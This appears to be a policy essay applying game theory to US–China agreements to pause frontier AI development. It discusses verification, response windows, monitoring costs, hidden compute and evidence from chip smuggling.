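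The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could meet the nuclear condition. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a disarming first strike would need a great many things to go right in an operation nobody could test beforehand. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or choose its moves at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. A country that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade and can resist coercion over its vital interests.

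If Fearon is right, the losing country survives as an independent power and the game continues. But nuclear weapons are a poor punishment for breaching a compute cap, because no one would believe a threat to use them over a training run. The injured country would need a lesser response, and the defector's lead, if large, could leave it with few options.

Governments also act on what they believe, even when they are wrong. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same volume, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were technically impossible. Likewise, the w in the calculation above is the would-be defector's own estimate of the probability, so a leader who overestimates AI may cheat for a prize that does not exist.

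### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

So far the payoffs have been those of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would cheat if it could get away with it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each government would prefer mutual restraint and would race only from fear that the other was racing. In their view, the assumptions that make superintelligence attractive also make the race extremely dangerous. A weapon able to overpower a superpower would give rivals a reason to attack before it was ready. Losing control of it would threaten the country that built it, and the few people in command of it could overturn that country's own political order.

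*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, offers a model for comparing the two views. The model can produce either game, despite the paper's title. In it, exactly one of two countries develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which stands for accidents, misuse and war.

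Accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left-hand side, the game is a coordination game, also called a trust dilemma. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left-hand side is 2, so raising c from 1 to 3 changes the game into a coordination game.

| | c = 1: prisoner's dilemma | c = 3: trust dilemma |
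|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | It gets 7, the other gets 3 | It gets 5, the other gets 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |
| Best reply to restraint | Accelerate | Hold back |
| Best reply to acceleration | Accelerate | Accelerate |
| Purpose of observation | To deter cheating | To reassure |

In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival is complying gives a government no reason to comply. Observation helps only by letting the injured side respond in a later round, so it is useless if there isn't one. In the trust dilemma, the same proof is enough reason to comply, even in a single-round game. But the government needs the evidence before it decides, and a false alarm can start a race that neither side wanted.

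A government doesn't need perfect evidence that its rival will hold back. With c = 3, it does best by holding back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least two-thirds. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, 11 per cent confidence in the rival's restraint is enough to make holding back the better choice. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

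That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 0. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes, but a payoff of 0 makes it only one point worse than a mutual race. If the payoff were −10, the required confidence would rise to 58 per cent.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both see the same risks and rewards, which they list as a limit of their model. If Beijing believed c was 3 and Washington believed it was 1, Washington would accelerate whatever it saw Beijing do. Beijing would then accelerate too, although it would have preferred mutual restraint. A trust dilemma therefore requires each government to know how the other views the risk, which is much harder to observe than a data centre.

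### When any round could be the last

Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version of their model. In each round there is a probability p that nobody develops AGI and the game continues. The countries then collect returns from ordinary AI progress: C each if both hold back, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If one accelerates, both do so from then on. Restraint lasts if

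c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

When p is close to 1, AGI is far off and restraint holds as long as C is greater than D. An example where AGI is nearer can use the familiar payoffs C = 3, D = 1 and F = 5, with c still 1 and x still 0.25.

| Advantage of being first, A − B | Restraint lasts if the chance of AGI in each round is below |
|---|---|
| 8 | 50% |
| 80 | 23% |
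| 800 | 9% |

With a very large prize and three-month rounds, restraint would fail once both governments put the chance of AGI in the next quarter above 9 per cent. The model keeps this chance, p, fixed, but in practice expectations change. If both sides could foresee when it would pass 9 per cent, they would have something close to a known last round, and cooperation could unravel well before then.

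The model probably understates the temptation to defect in one respect. In the model, acceleration changes which country reaches AGI first but not how soon it arrives, whereas a real sprint might also end the game sooner. Because punishment requires detection, Abraham and colleagues regard verification as even more relevant in the repeated game than in the single round.

### How people behave in a race

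*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of these pressures on people recruited online. Two participants, each playing a company, repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units.

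Unsafe also earned more than Safe in every round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. But a player who won or tied might lose everything. The probability was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The opponent's last move predicted them much better, with the odds of a player choosing Unsafe about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

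Evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is only just statistically significant, and only when the analysis also accounts for first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. All the findings about opponents and race position came from exploratory analysis and need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

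The game also did not allow hidden defection, because participants saw each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round. Two Unsafe players earned more per round than two Safe ones, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm both countries. The experiment does suggest that many people reciprocate even when there is a prize for winning. Seeing the other player show restraint or take a risk made a player more likely to do the same.

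### Whether a close race favours a truce

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that near-equality should make both countries more willing to stop. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched some of the leading American systems of the time. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts ten miles away may sensibly run, but two runners on the same starting line should agree to cancel the race.

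They recognise that AI development may have no finishing line and that a lead may grow, because better AI can speed up further progress. Each step ahead would then be worth more than the one before. But they argue that the first steps away from a tie are worth the least, and that the other side can match them.

This reasoning is persuasive if the advantage grows smoothly with the lead. But if the first country to reach some threshold wins, a small secret gain is most valuable when the rivals are level, because it can decide the winner. Stafford and Trager also find that the gap can be too small for a deal, which is another reason for caution. The runners in the example can see each other stop, whereas Goldstein and Salib accept that each country would worry about a secret effort by the other. They propose a joint laboratory that stays at the frontier. Inspectors would then only need to be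 confident that nobody had a better model, and would not have to see every project in either country.

### Whether the prize makes racing rational anyway

A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is much more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but fear a rival's victory more. Because a catastrophe would hurt both governments but only one would gain supremacy, each treats the danger as a given and races.

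RAND's model shows when this is correct. If the rival is certain to accelerate, both countries bear c whether or not the other accelerates too, so accelerating is the better choice however large c is. If the rival is holding back, a country that accelerates creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, so racing is rational only if the expected advantage is larger than c. The Lowy argument therefore holds if the prize outweighs the danger, or if a government no longer expects the rival to hold back. Evidence of restraint can change the choice only in the second case.

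Katzke and Futerman give an example in which inspections could change a government's decision to build a superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards these two outcomes as equally bad. If it were concerned only with survival, it would go ahead. If inspections convinced it that the chance of China building one was below 10 per cent, it would stop.

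## How much time a country has to answer a secret advance

A hidden defection ends the game only if the injured side cannot respond in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower. It estimates how long each would have to respond to a breakout, a secret advance meant to win a lead, and what it would cost to deter one. Several of its inputs are judgments from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China. The results therefore describe a scenario and are not forecasts for the two countries.

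### Catch-up time

Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. This is because it progresses partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader, for instance when companies train their models on the outputs of the leader's models. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, so diffusion slows.

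Suppose the follower's own research closes a fixed amount a of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a share b of whatever gap remains. A gap of G then shrinks by a + bG per month and reaches zero after

T* = (1/b) × ln(1 + bG/a) months.

The raw lead is shorter. Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace advanced at a + bG per month, so it was G/(a + bG) months behind.

If the gap is 100 units and the raw lead is six months, the follower begins by closing 16.7 units a month, about 3.4 through its own research and 13.3 through diffusion. Six months into the halt, 31 units remain. Diffusion now adds only about 4 units a month, and the follower needs another six months to close the rest of the gap.

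Nobody has measured these shares. The AI Futures Project judged that the US is four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, since much Chinese progress relies on American models and algorithms. Gan calculated how much diffusion would make both judgments true. By the formula above, diffusion would have to account for 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80 per cent if it is six and 58 per cent if it is eight. In the full model, where better AI also speeds up research, the figure for a six-month lead is 81 per cent.

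There is better evidence for the raw lead. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. But Stanford University's AI Index concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by only 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Both readings could be right, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. There is no comparable evidence for the year-long catch-up time, since the leading country has never halted.

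A leader could also slow down without halting. In the model, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, and keeping that pace takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute. But a leader that slowed to that pace would end up so narrowly ahead that it would have almost no time to respond to anything.

### The response window

A paused leader that learns of a breakout has to restart before the follower draws level:

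detection delay + time to restart < catch-up time.

The response window is the time the defector needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart, and convincing evidence of the secret advance must arrive within it. If the pause is due to end sooner, the leader restarts on schedule and the window matters less.

Gan's main example sets the time to restart at zero. That suits a country whose chips are serving customers and could switch to training at once, but not one that would have to build new capacity. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows 12 months. It therefore recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement.

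Others have proposed similar tests. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible agreements by how much the first defector would raise its chance of winning the race. It favours verified agreements because they make a large lead harder to build. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay, borrows from the nuclear deal that aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. It measures the time needed to reach dangerous capabilities rather than to pass a rival, and recommends a target of two to three years so that the actual time is at least one year. A 12-month catch-up time would leave no such margin for error.

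### The price of deterrence

Having time to respond does not guarantee that a rival will comply. Gan therefore adds a game in which each country decides whether to join an agreement, then whether to keep it. The payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control of AI is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one breaks out unanswered. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A catastrophe destroys everything of value. In the notation used so far, the payoffs are:

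| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: breaking out unanswered | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R: both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| P: both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: waiting while the rival breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. They first agree on a monitoring intensity m, the average number of findings per month that a breakout would produce. If one breaks out and a finding arrives within the response window w, the other restarts and both get the racing payoff P. If no finding arrives in time, the breakout succeeds.

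A breakout escapes detection throughout the window with probability e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as breaking out when

e^(−mw) × (T − P) ≤ R − P.

Taking logarithms gives the first bound:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − P)/(R − P)) = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

Gan calls ξ the breakout temptation. With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032, which means one finding every 31 months on average. The chance of detection within the window is then only about 32 per cent. That is enough to deter cheating because a cheat gains 0.7 if the breakout succeeds and loses 1.5 if the rival detects it in time.

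Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so the second bound on m is a maximum of 1.5/27 = 0.0556. Cooperation is possible only if the first bound is no higher than the second, which requires a window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The agreement is safe only because a government with these payoffs would not attempt a breakout. If Washington misjudged how much Beijing wanted a lead, monitoring would probably not save the agreement. Cutting the success rate to 10 per cent in a 12-month window would take six times the minimum level of monitoring, at a cost of 5.2, more than three times what either country gains. Even with the most monitoring that both would pay for, a breakout at the start of the pause would have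 about a 51 per cent chance of success.

### Why the window shrinks

During a pause, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity every year. A breakout later in the pause starts from the same capability level but with more compute, so it closes the same gap sooner.

| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
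|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. After that, the monitoring needed would leave each country with less than the payoff of 1.0 it gets from racing, so neither would pay for it. A fixed detection deadline also becomes inadequate as the window shrinks. An inspection system that finds any breakout within ten months is good enough at the start, but by month 12 it could report a breakout more than a month after the follower had caught up.

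The date depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the main example | Cooperation lasts until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
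| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

With cheaper monitoring, cooperation does not break down at month 31.8. The planned pause lasts 36 months, so it would end before a breakout begun at month 31.8 or later could succeed. If restarting took four months, as Finke's construction figure suggests, cooperation would last only until about month 4.

The matched safety research in the table is a term the two countries would write into the agreement and verify. It makes complying safer but does not slow a breakout. The added safety raises the payoff for a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6, so each country has less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. Cooperation then needs a window of only 5.44 months. Gan found in a simulation that matched research cut the risk of a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan then reduced the 10 per cent risk assumed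 in the game by the same proportion, so the size of the benefit is a rough illustration.

Slowing the follower also leaves more time to respond. In the simulations, halving the rate of diffusion added 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity added 1.3 months. On these figures, protecting American models and algorithms better would help more than slowing the growth of Chinese computing power, though Gan did not estimate the cost of either.

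### When the rivals are close

The follower in the main example is weak. The leader could match the follower's own research with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, which seems low for a country with large AI laboratories. Gan tested stronger followers that are still six months behind but depend less on diffusion.

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Cooperation lasts until month |
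|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 | It cannot start |
| None, and compute equal to the leader's | 4.4 | It cannot start |

Deterring the follower in the last row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with this follower could start but would last only about five months.

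If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead. The other country can respond only if a small lead is harmless. Gan finds that cooperation cannot start if a lead of six months' full-speed progress is decisive. Cooperation lasts 5.7 months if a decisive lead takes nine months of such progress, and 12.4 months if it takes twelve.

These results count against Goldstein and Salib's argument that a truce is more likely when countries are nearly equal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which two countries choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. When the two are nearly equal, each is most tempted to sprint, and fear that the other will move first can push both into a race.

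Equal stakes help cooperation last, however, and the main example gives each country half of the control that a race would decide. If the follower expected only 45 per cent, it would gain less from cooperating and more from a successful breakout, so cooperation would end at month 10.8. If it expected 55 per cent, cooperation would last until month 25.7.

### Whether a country would really restart

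Detection deters a breakout only if the injured country would then restart its own programme. In the main example it would, because racing pays 1.0 and waiting pays 0.6. Restarting gives it an even share of control, worth 2, if the world survives the race. It also brings extra development costs and a greater risk of catastrophe. The threat is credible when

chance of surviving a race × value of the recovered share > extra cost of development + extra risk to survival.

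With the main figures, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were above 53 per cent instead of 40, with everything else unchanged, the injured country would do better to wait. A country considering cheating could foresee this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

The risk in Gan's simulation is well above that level. It uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if one country develops AI at full speed, rising to 80 per cent if two race. At that risk, the leader would not respond to a breakout at the start of the pause. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the leader's threat to respond becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

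A lower risk does not solve the problem. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but a pause prevents less harm, so the countries will pay less to monitor it. Cooperation ends almost immediately, or at month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The 18.9 months in the main example depend on risks between these two cases, high enough to make a pause worth paying for and low enough to make the threat to restart credible.

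Governments would face this choice with poor information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, warns that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a rival's covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Countries could instead agree on a punishment that does not require a race. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, a breakdown would lead to the destruction of computing capacity built since the deal, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

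### How much rests on the assumptions

The payoffs are the weakest part of the model, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Small changes to the payoffs can change the result. An unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 in the model, but if it were worth more than about 3.9 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the agreement could not start even with a 12-month window.

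Deterrence would be unnecessary if a lone breakout carried a chance of catastrophe above 34 per cent instead of 20. A breakout would then be worth less than a joint pause, so neither country would want to attempt one, and the game would be a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues go further, finding that when the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the value of winning, each country pauses out of self-interest, without any threat. They cite open letters and opinion polls to argue that concern about superintelligence is rising, but these are weak evidence of what the two governments believe.

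Gan also assumes that every finding is true. Suppose instead there is a 10 per cent chance that a false finding sets off a race, whether or not anyone has cheated. The gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.35, each country will pay less for monitoring, and cooperation ends at about month 16. More intensive monitoring might also produce more false alarms, which would end cooperation even earlier.

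The burden of monitoring counted here includes resources but not the military secrets that inspectors might learn. If losing those secrets raised the total burden by more than about three-quarters, the agreement could not start.

The model treats each review date separately, and a breakout ends the game. In practice, both governments could foresee that cooperation would stop being worthwhile around month 19, and knowing when the last round would come could cause the agreement to collapse earlier. Gan notes that repeated renewals could help by giving future rounds more weight in each government's present decisions.

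The model fixes the leader's own response window at 12 months, even though Chinese officials would have as much reason to fear an American breakout. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and if 12 months of full-speed American progress would be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that catching up with a paused rival is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats for the whole 36 months overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first, at month 39.6, when its AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout therefore matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then, such as for coercion or sabotage. If Katzke and Futerman are right that slow, modest leads seldom become decisive, countries would have longer to respond than Gan's window suggests.

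The benefit of a long pause is also uncertain, because it depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. After a 24-month joint pause, the simulated chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent if it can, and 79 per cent if it cannot and the follower carries on to the final stage.

The finding that the window shrinks is much more robust than any of the dates. In every case Gan tested where the countries had some time to respond at the start, they had less by month 24. The result depends only on a frozen frontier and growing research capacity. The capability gap alone is therefore a poor guide to how long an agreement can last, and inspections have to become faster as the pause goes on.

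In this model, an agreement that also froze each country's research capacity would keep the time to respond from shrinking. The AI Futures Project worries about the opposite case, in which unused chips accumulate like "dry tinder" and allow very fast progress once an agreement collapses. Limiting chips might not be enough, because better algorithms could keep raising capabilities even under a ban on large training runs, so the draft treaty restricts research as well as training. *AI breakout time* proposes lowering the permitted level of capability whenever a more efficient method leaks. New methods are harder for inspectors to detect than chips, since only a few researchers may know them.

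## Secret training runs and unreleased models

A country that broke an AI agreement in secret could hide a data centre, a training run or a finished model. A hidden facility is a data centre unknown to the rival. Hidden use is forbidden or undeclared training inside a data centre that the rival knows about. An unreleased model is a finished system that its developer keeps for its own staff or shares only with its government.

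| | What there is to see | When a rival could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden facility | Chip purchases, construction, power supply, staff | From the first purchases, perhaps a year or more before any model exists |
| Hidden use | Records of what the chips did, and people who know | During the run if the rival can check the records, otherwise perhaps never |
| Unreleased model | Leaks, official briefings, effects of using the model | After training, and often only at release |

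Not all of this secrecy is defection. Under a cap on training compute, a company that stays below the cap has complied even if it never releases the model, no matter how capable the model is.

### How much computing power a country could hide

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development together. A supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert and hide chips, begun a year before the deal, could gain China between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 per cent interval, and it assumes that the US government does its part competently.

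The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario, explains the reasoning. Few companies can design AI chips and few factories can make them, so the two governments could jointly control new supply. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and the sales records of firms such as Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, would lead to most of the others. The forecasters expect these methods to locate 98.5 per cent of all chips.

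The remainder is a small share of the total but still a large amount of computing power. Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each matching one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The scenario has about 200 million of these worldwide at the start of 2029, and 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch, a secret Chinese project has 500,000. That is about three-quarters of what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

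The estimate covers only a Chinese effort, but the United States could probably hide the same amount more easily. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To hide 1.4 per cent of the world total, China would have had to conceal 15 per cent of its own stock, while the rest of the world, where American companies own most of the chips, would have had to conceal only 1.5 per cent. Washington can also ask Nvidia where its chips went, but Beijing could do so only if the agreement gave it that right.

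### Whether so small a project could matter

The forecasters expect a hidden project to be slow because compute drives much of AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculated that a country secretly using 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

A reader of the scenario questioned why the secret project seems to need until about 2044 when, without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in about 2031, a year after the pause begins. The AI Futures Project replied that the difference was mainly compute. About 100 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research in the open, 200 times as many as the secret project has. If progress depended on compute alone, the secret project would need 200 years to match one year of the open projects' work. The 14-year estimate therefore assumes that the secret project makes up much of the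 difference in other ways.

A secret project could use other people's research, because the scenario requires developers to publish their methods. The AI Futures Project tries to limit this by having the open projects improve mainly through more compute, which a secret project cannot copy. The plan is weaker if someone finds a method that needs far less compute. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if both governments learned of an extremely efficient method, each could run many superintelligent systems without the other knowing. The deal would then last only if each government feared the technology enough to hold back even when unobserved.

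A small secret project also matters more when everyone else has stopped. The AI Futures Project thinks 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage while open development continues, but might bring an advantage under a complete shutdown. After a decade of improving its methods, such a project could be only a few years from automating AI research. A stricter agreement would therefore need better detection.

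A defender of the shutdown replied that espionage would have more than a 70 per cent chance of finding such a project, that chips wear out after about five years, and that turning a secret AI into military power would require visible factories. The 70 per cent figure is a guess, but if correct, it would be enough to deter cheating in the earlier example with δ = 0.9, where a covert project was worthwhile only if more than 44 per cent of such projects were never found. That detection rate would not be enough if the prize were larger.

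### What chip smuggling shows about detection

Chip smuggling provides some evidence of how well one government can track AI hardware into another's territory. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them there.

C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026 (*Covert Compute*, 2026). It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Some buyers hardly hid their purchases, which C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists as recorded in Chinese government documents. These include restricted networking equipment for a medical AI platform at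 Peking University.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, and other estimates are far higher. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023 they had expected a concerted smuggling effort to move about 12,500 chips in 2024, so their central figure rose elevenfold. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations, most of them unproven in court, account for about 282,000.

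Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate, so these figures do not provide a measured one. It used a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its separate estimate from the resale market in China, about 700,000, is a partial check. That would mean the public allegations cover about 40 per cent of the total. But the estimate ranges from 230,000 to 2.3 million, so it is compatible with any detection rate above about 12 per cent.

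Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Large operations may be easier for investigators to find, in which case a secret project with hundreds of thousands of chips would run a higher risk of being caught than a typical smuggler. Or there may be other large operations that nobody has found.

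Epoch AI's central estimate implies that about 380,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China without coming to public attention, even if every chip in the publicly alleged cases arrived. That was 1.7 per cent of world compute at the time, slightly more than the AI Futures Project's upper figure for a hidden project. However, smugglers took several years to move that many chips, under weak enforcement, and the chips went to many different buyers.

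Evidence also comes late. C4ADS published its findings at least eight months after the last of the 50 shipments and more than two and a half years after the first. In the repeated game with three-month rounds and a δ of 0.9, cooperation could survive a delay of at most 18 months. Governments sometimes know earlier than the public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, put a hold on Supermicro shipments to a suspect company long before prosecutors published their indictment.

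The US government also lost track of chip sales that did not involve smuggling. In May 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing a rule that required licences for chip sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, without making clear whether those sales still needed licences. On 31 May 2026 it clarified that they did. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) interprets the new guidance as an admission that American firms may have made such sales for over a year. Nobody has published how many chips they sold, and the buyers may keep using them for now. Better intelligence would not have solved this problem, because sellers and officials lacked a clear rule to apply.

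An AI agreement could detect violations better than export controls have, because it could provide inspectors and access to manufacturers' records. Grunewald and Fist report that BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and that Chinese law and a bilateral agreement limit its investigations inside China. But smuggling may be easier to discover than a secret state project. Smugglers have to advertise to find customers, and reselling the chips is legal in China, so journalists can interview the sellers. A secret state project would have no customers and could punish anyone who talked. If its chance of discovery were only 25 per cent, the rate Epoch AI assumes for smuggling, the threat of punishment in the earlier example would not deter it.

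Another approach is to count a country's chips and look for any that are missing from known sites, but outsiders cannot yet do this for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every known source of supply. A second ChinaTalk article estimated what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and reached almost the same total, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The second article acknowledges that the two estimates could both be wrong in ways that happen to match. An error of a fifth would be 560,000 H100-equivalents, more than the whole secret project in *AI 2040*. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also expects China to conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses so that the United States cannot predict its progress.

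### Undeclared work in a known data centre

Counting chips does not show what they are used for. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, points out that data centres and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could require operators to produce usage logs. Without such logs, a data centre serving customers can look much like one training a forbidden model.

A rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose a declared site has a million H100-equivalents, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training makes use of 40 per cent of that. In 90 days a tenth of the site could perform

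100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the agreed cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, this run would use three times that amount while the other nine-tenths of the site was used for permitted work. A larger breach would require more of the site or more time.

Hidden use of existing chips requires no new buildings, so it gives none of the early warning that a hidden facility might. It could also begin immediately, without a year of diverting chips. The AI Futures Project proposes moving nearly all chips to licensed sites, where each side's auditors would check the monitoring equipment. That equipment would take one or two years to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten. An agreement that began sooner would have to rely on paper records, visiting inspectors and informants.

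### Splitting a run across several sites

Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange updates constantly. New methods reduce that traffic. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described research at Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed between sites by a factor of about 100, in tests on models with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers). He argued that such methods break the assumption, common in AI policy, that governments can control AI development by watching large data centres.

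So far the effect has been smaller than that suggests. The largest decentralised run on loosely connected computers was only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Large companies can train at much larger scales by linking their own data centres, as Google did for its first Gemini model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its sites with optical fibre.

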